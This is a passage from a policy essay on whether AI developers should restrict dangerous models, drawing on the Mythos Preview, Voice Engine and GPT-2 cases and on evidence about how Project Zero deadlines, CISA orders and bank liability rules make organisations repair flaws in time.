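Lambert, though irritated, also judged the new warning on its evidence. He thought the danger to computer systems far more tangible than the mostly hypothetical risks people had attached to GPT-4. Both sceptics were well informed, but a dentist's office or a small water company cannot check the history of OpenBSD and is more likely to judge a warning by how the last few turned out. Warning fatigue, if it exists, is probably found among organisations like these.

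Defenders of the 2019 decision reply that early caution did little harm. OpenAI's delay kept researchers from using the largest model for some months, and Brundage argues that nobody could be sure beforehand that it would be harmless. The same reasoning applies to people deciding whether to act on a warning. Suppose that acting on a warning costs a bank $1 million and saves it $50 million if the warning is right. The bank should act whenever it thinks the warning has more than a 2% chance of being right, and it would still come out ahead if nine warnings in ten were false.

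This argument is convincing for a single warning, but it leaves out the chance that each false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next true one. The developer that raises the alarm bears little of that harm. The calculation also assumes that the bank knows what to spend its million dollars on, which it could not have learned from the GPT-2 warning.

### Who gets protected first

Willison called the restriction "bad news" for people outside the chosen group. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the same objection in more detail in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have weak defences, and called Project Glasswing "important but insufficient". OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* likewise contrasted large companies, which can spend heavily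 on their own security, with everyone else.

Such places get some of the protection through suppliers' updates, and an open release would not have made access equal either. Lambert guessed that a model of the size he imagined for Mythos would need something like 100 high-end chips to run, at about $10,000 a day. His point was that few attackers could afford this, but the same is true of rural hospitals. A large bank could pay it easily, while a rural hospital could not, and would have no staff to act on the results. Renting the model by the hour would lower the price for both hospitals and criminals. The hospital's main handicap is a lack of money and staff, which it has whether or not the model is restricted. Restriction does the most harm to small organisations with good engineers, because they could have used the model to protect themselves.

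The complaint about power is harder to answer. Anthropic picked the partners, decided when to add more, and published the figures outsiders used to judge the programme. Lambert thought it untenable for essential international infrastructure to depend "fully on a single private company". Willison replied that the risks were credible and that extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off". Both can be right, because Willison was defending a head start and Lambert was describing a permanent arrangement. The objection to one company choosing who may defend themselves is weak in the first weeks, when the alternative is to let attackers choose, but it gets stronger each month the arrangement continues.

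The publicity is real too, but it proves little. A company can profit from a warning that happens to be true.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument mainly at government. They were answering the writer Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI's dangers might justify extraordinary rules on what companies can sell. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Such measures need correspondingly strong justification.

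They think the justification fails for AI because, as Toner also argued, the restriction will not last long. A government determined to stop a dangerous ability from spreading would have to license new models, then restrict open ones, and might end up controlling where researchers can travel. If restriction can gain only "a few months", the urgent job is resilience. They want experts to use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. They also suggest better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, which helps against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

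Their best historical example is the *fuzzer*, a program that feeds other software odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws faster than any human for years, and anyone can download one. Attackers had them too, but defenders gained more because they know their own systems better and can search them more deeply.

The comparison with fuzzers works better for finding flaws than for exploiting them. A fuzzer mostly shows its user that a program has crashed. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Willison, Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Giving everyone a tool that both finds flaws and writes attacks is riskier than giving everyone a fuzzer. The two authors also concede that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds knocking leading shopping and search sites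 offline before the defences improved.

They say governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and Washington is bad at all of these, whereas restricting a company takes one signature. This suggests that holding systems back could also slow preparation, because officials who have restricted a model may feel that they have dealt with the problem. The worry is plausible, and the order of 12 June that shut down Anthropic's newest models shows how quickly officials can impose a restriction. But in the same month the US government also ordered its departments to patch software faster, so restriction had not obviously replaced preparation there.

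Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access "might be helpful in the short run", and that early government testing could give defenders more time. Lambert called the lag of 6 to 18 months before open models catch up "a total blessing". But these critics reject a plan that depends on the lag lasting.

### When each side is right

People learn more from an early release than from a delay when mistakes are easy to correct and nobody can tell what needs changing until people use the system. Universities after ChatGPT fit that description. GPT-2 more or less fit it too, since people mostly talked about misuse rather than carrying it out.

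It also has the stronger argument when criminals can already buy an equivalent tool. OpenAI's decision to withhold Voice Engine denied a benefit to patients like the one in Rhode Island but took little away from fraudsters, who could use ElevenLabs. It is less clear that the decision slowed the banks' preparation, since a bank could also have used ElevenLabs to clone a voice and test its voice check.

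Restricting a system is easier to justify than releasing it when one early misuse could do irreversible damage and a small group can fix the problem for everyone. Both conditions held for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mozilla could fix Firefox for all its users without any of them using the model, and a wave of break-ins would have taught people little that Mozilla's engineers did not already know from the bug reports.

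The balance between a restriction's benefits and harms can shift while it is in force. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August, attackers had an open model that could build complete attacks. Defenders outside Anthropic's programme could download it too, but they still could not use the stronger model that Anthropic's partners had. Each month after that, the restriction held attackers back less, without becoming any less of a hindrance to those defenders.

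## What makes organisations act in time?

When Project Zero, a security team at Google, finds a flaw in a program, it tells the maker privately and gives the date it will publish the details. By 3 November 2026, the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of that year's reports, and makers had resolved 37 of them in time, going by the public list in Project Zero's *reporting transparency*. OpenAI set no deadline when it asked banks to stop relying on voiceprints, and large financial firms were still using them more than two years later.

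Repairing one program is easier than changing how a bank identifies its customers, so the comparison isn't fair. But software repair is similar to the AI cases, and researchers in that field have measured what makes organisations act on a warning.

### The 90-day deadline

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it pointed to cybersecurity, a field that had long debated when to publish dangerous findings. Under the older custom, the software's maker decided when a flaw became public. Google's researchers followed this custom for over a decade, according to Project Zero (2019). Many flaws took more than six months to fix, and some were never fixed. A maker had little reason to hurry while it believed that only it and the finder knew about a flaw, but attackers were finding many of the same flaws.

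Project Zero therefore took the decision away from the maker. From 2021 until November 2026, its rule worked like this:

1. The team sends the maker a detailed report, which states the deadline.
2. The maker has 90 days to get a patch to users. It can have 14 more if it promises to finish within them.
3. If the patch comes in time, the team waits 30 days for people to install it, then publishes the details.
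4. If no patch is coming, the team publishes on day 90 anyway.

For a flaw that attackers are already using, the maker gets only seven days.

Project Zero cannot fine a company that misses its deadline for repairing a flaw, but it can publish the flaw, and the company then has to explain to its customers why the flaw is public and still unrepaired. The team argued that publication did those customers little harm, because one report usually describes only part of a complete attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another way in. This argument is weaker now that AI models can build the rest.

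### Does publication speed up repair?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from SecurityFocus, a website that listed flaws, and CERT, a centre that passes reports of flaws to software makers. Using a *hazard model*, they estimated the chance that a maker that had not yet patched a flaw would do so at a given moment. Publishing the flaw multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. Makers also patched severe flaws faster and were slower to patch flaws that CERT had not published.

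If 1% of the flaws still unpatched got a patch each day, half of all the flaws would have one after about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, this would take about 27 days.

This estimate measures the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is supposed to work earlier, by making the maker expect publication. The result also depends on the method. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reused the team's data from 2001 to 2003 and found that, before any adjustment, makers took longer to patch the published flaws. The blog attributed this to people tending to report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers fixing those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, it concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch, and later revised this to 63%.

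Those two figures should not count as support for Arora and colleagues. In this kind of model, a positive number means a higher chance of a patch and so a shorter wait. The first set of results on the blog therefore seems to favour private reporting, the opposite of the blog's conclusion. According to the blog, the model also fits the data very poorly. The evidence that publication speeds repair comes mainly from the original study, which included a check of its result against a second set of data.

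Pressure can also come from other companies. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws shared by several makers' products. How quickly a maker patched depended on which other makers shared the flaw, even when they were not competitors. One possible reason is that the first patch reveals the flaw to anyone who studies it, which endangers the other makers' customers. Banks don't face this pressure over voiceprints, because a bank that stops using them does not make other banks more vulnerable.

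### Project Zero's record

Vendors have taken 90 days or less to fix about 85% of the flaws Project Zero has reported since its early days, according to figures from Google (2015), Schoen (2022) and the team's later counts.

| Flaws | Number | Resolved within 90 days | Within 14 more days | Later, or still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by February 2015 | 154 | 85% | No extension yet | 15% |
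| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Reported 2019–2021 and since fixed | 346 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Reported in 2026, deadline passed by 3 November | 46 | 80% | 7% | 13% |

The numbers for 2026 are too small to prove a decline. Five of the six flaws still open were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, and Google had known about two of them for 231 days. Google has thousands of engineers and still missed a deadline set by its own staff, so the threat of publication does not guarantee a fix.

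Project Zero's record can't show how much difference the deadline made, because every report has one. The average repair time fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021, but the team also changed which products it examined. Project Zero has better evidence from individual makers. When it compared reports on the same product over seven years, it found that one maker had become 40% faster to respond. Another maker doubled how often it released security updates.

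Some of that speed may have come from delaying other repairs. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritise its reports over those that arrive without a deadline. If an engineer sets aside one repair to finish another, users are safer only if the flaw fixed first was the more dangerous one.

Schoen also measured how long each stage of a fix took in three browsers whose code is public. Apple's browser engine, WebKit, took about 12 days to produce a patch and another 61 to release it to users. Google's Chrome took 5 days to produce a patch and another 25 to release it. Most of the delay came after engineers had solved the problem, and for two months anyone could read WebKit's patch and work out the flaw. Microsoft used the 14-day extension more than any other maker, probably because it releases most of its patches once a month. Releasing updates more often could save companies like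 these more time than writing patches faster.

### From 90 days to 30

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero announced that its 90-day disclosure deadline had become too long. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that AI had made attackers more likely to find the same flaw during the wait and had let them work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team has also dropped the 14-day extension and the 30-day wait after a patch, so it will publish on the deadline regardless of whether or when the maker releases a patch. Under a 90-day deadline, users have 70 days to install a patch released on day 20 before the details come out, but only one day if it is released on day 89.

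The 2026 list suggests how hard the new deadlines will be to meet. Makers resolved 37 of the 46 reports within 90 days, but only 21 within 60 and 15 within 30. Some could no doubt have gone faster, since they had little reason to finish early. But they will also have more reports to handle. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and on 30 October it sent Apple nine reports in one day.

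Makers told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could backfire. Engineers might put off fixing a serious flaw that has no deadline to fix a minor one that does, and a company that could not finish in 30 days might stop trying. Project Zero is shortening the deadline in steps partly for these reasons.

### Orders from CISA

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw instead of threatening to publish it. These agencies used to have 14 to 21 days to fix most flaws that attackers were already using, but in June 2026 a CISA directive set a three-day limit for the most dangerous ones (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported that agencies had until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites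 use.

An agency can meet such a deadline even if no patch exists. It may instead disable the affected software or take it off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). Either step will interrupt a service, but the agency can take it alone. A bank could similarly switch off its voice check and send callers to another check long before it had a better system.

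It is too early to say how well the directive works, because agencies have 180 days, until 7 December, to bring in the full scheme. Judging it would require comparing how federal agencies and similar organisations that CISA cannot give orders to, such as state governments, handled the same flaw over the same weeks, not just listing the deadlines met. Even that comparison would mix the effect of the order with the effect of the warning, unless both groups had heard about the flaw at the same time.

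### Making banks pay

Britain has tried to change banks' behaviour through liability. Since October 2024 it has required them to reimburse many victims of payment fraud, including people tricked into sending the money themselves. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost, so both have a reason to stop a payment to a criminal who has imitated a customer's grandson. The regulator does not have to tell them how. This suits a threat that changes quickly, because a rule about voiceprints would not stop a fake video call.

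Reimbursement is much easier to measure than prevention. A victim who gets the money back has still been defrauded, so a rise in refunds does not mean a fall in fraud. If losses fall, the cause may be the reimbursement rule, better filtering by telephone companies, or criminals moving to other methods. The rule took effect for banks across the country on the same day, so there is no similar group of British banks outside it for comparison.

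### Five conditions

The evidence suggests that a warning works best when somebody is able to make the repair, knows the date, pays a price for missing it, has enough staff, and has to show progress in public. No study has tested all five conditions together, so they are a hypothesis. Three of the warnings meet them to very different degrees:

| Condition | Project Zero's reports | Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers, 2026 | OpenAI's request to banks, 2024 |
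|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody able to make the repair | The software's maker | The maintainers | Each bank, for its own customers |
| A known date | Day 90 | By custom, 90 days | None |
| A price for missing it | Publication | Possible publication | None from OpenAI |
| Enough staff | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Progress in public | A list of every report | A running total | None |

Staffing probably explains much of the gap between Project Zero's results and Anthropic's, where maintainers had patched 12% of the reports by November. But open-source projects can act quickly. Project Zero's 2026 list includes ten reports to the Linux kernel, the font program FreeType and the image library libheif whose deadlines had passed. All ten were resolved within 31 days, and FreeType's were each resolved within four. Between 2019 and 2021, Linux took an average of 25 days to fix a reported bug,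 while Microsoft took 83.

These projects got a handful of reports each, from a team that checks its findings carefully and often suggests a patch. Anthropic sent thousands, most of them without an independent check. The number of reports per engineer and the work each report takes seem to matter more than whether the project is open-source.

The case for making progress public is the weakest of the five. Project Zero has publicly listed its reports soon after sending them only since 2025, and the overdue Pixel flaws stayed on the list for months. We can't learn much from the banks' example about which condition matters most, because OpenAI's request had no deadline, no penalty for inaction and no public measure of progress.

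### No date and no single repairer

Project Zero can hold software vendors to a deadline because it decides when to publish the flaws it finds. An AI developer can delay its own release, but it can't control when other companies offer the same capability. A bank that timed its defences to the release of OpenAI's Voice Engine would still be waiting, years after criminals could buy a voice clone elsewhere.

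It would be safer for a developer to forecast when a comparable system will arrive, and update the forecast often, than to copy Project Zero and promise to release its model on a fixed day, whether or not defenders are ready. A fixed date would help defenders plan, but keeping the promise could be dangerous. When a vendor misses a Project Zero deadline, one flaw is exposed, whereas releasing a model like Claude Mythos Preview would help attackers with every unrepaired flaw it could find. Defenders would reasonably expect the developer to back down, and would then have less reason to hurry. They would have to treat a forecast with caution too, since the first open-weight rival arrived sooner than Anthropic predicted in June.

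The work in the AI cases is also spread over many organisations. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, described the same difficulty in products that contain other companies' technology, where the supplier, the product's maker and the user all have to act. If each acts in time in 80% of cases, independently of the others, only 51% of users are protected in time. Switching the world's cryptography requires many more than three parties to act.

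Project Zero has made exceptions for problems like this five times in 12 years, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies had to deal with together. The details stayed private for 216 days, more than twice the usual limit. Another was for a group of flaws in modem chips.

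A software maker that doesn't fix a flaw also faces complaints from its own customers. People harmed by a slow response to AI often cannot put the same pressure on the organisation responsible. For example, someone misled by a fake video may never find out, and so never complain to the platform that failed to label it.

### Measuring a country's capacity

Societies adapt to some new dangers without a plan, but Bernardi and colleagues argue that deliberate effort usually helps. Their example is road safety, where pedestrian deaths fell partly because people took more care and partly because of speed limits and public campaigns. A government planning such an effort for AI needs to know where it is weakest.

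Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to find out, with three groups of indicators:

- *Vulnerability* covers conditions that make harm likelier, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- *Coping capacity* covers what helps just after a shock, such as teams that respond to cyberattacks and the rate at which people install patches.
- *Adaptive capacity* covers policies that lower the risk over years, such as training more security specialists.

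They suggest that AI developers could use the results when assessing the risk of a release, and governments when deciding what to fund.

The team tried the framework on Australia, using public data about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological attacks. They identified several possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles, screening of orders for dangerous materials, and better security practice in government. The trial did not produce a score, and without a standard of adequate resilience or comparable figures for other countries, the team could not say whether Australia was prepared enough. Much of the data was out of date, and they found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use. They call the framework a preliminary input to other assessments, which is fair.

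Even with better data, the framework would mainly assess whole countries, while the organisations that have to act are particular banks, platforms and software makers. A country could score well and still have banks that transfer money with only a voice as proof of identity. Some of the suggested indicators are also weak proxies. One uses the number of people on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to estimate the supply of security professionals, although many of those users are students and hobbyists. The rate at which people install patches is a much better indicator because it measures protection directly and can change within weeks.

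Project Zero's list suggests a narrower measurement that tracks one action in a known set of organisations. Schoen asked software makers to publish their average repair times. Similarly, a bank supervisor could publish a figure every three months for the share of large banks that let a caller move money after passing only a voice check. The supervisor need not name the banks, so thieves would learn little from the figure.

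Such a figure would also help with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data leaves people unprotected. If the share of banks relying on voice authentication had not changed a year after OpenAI's request, the supervisor would have had good grounds to turn the request into an order.
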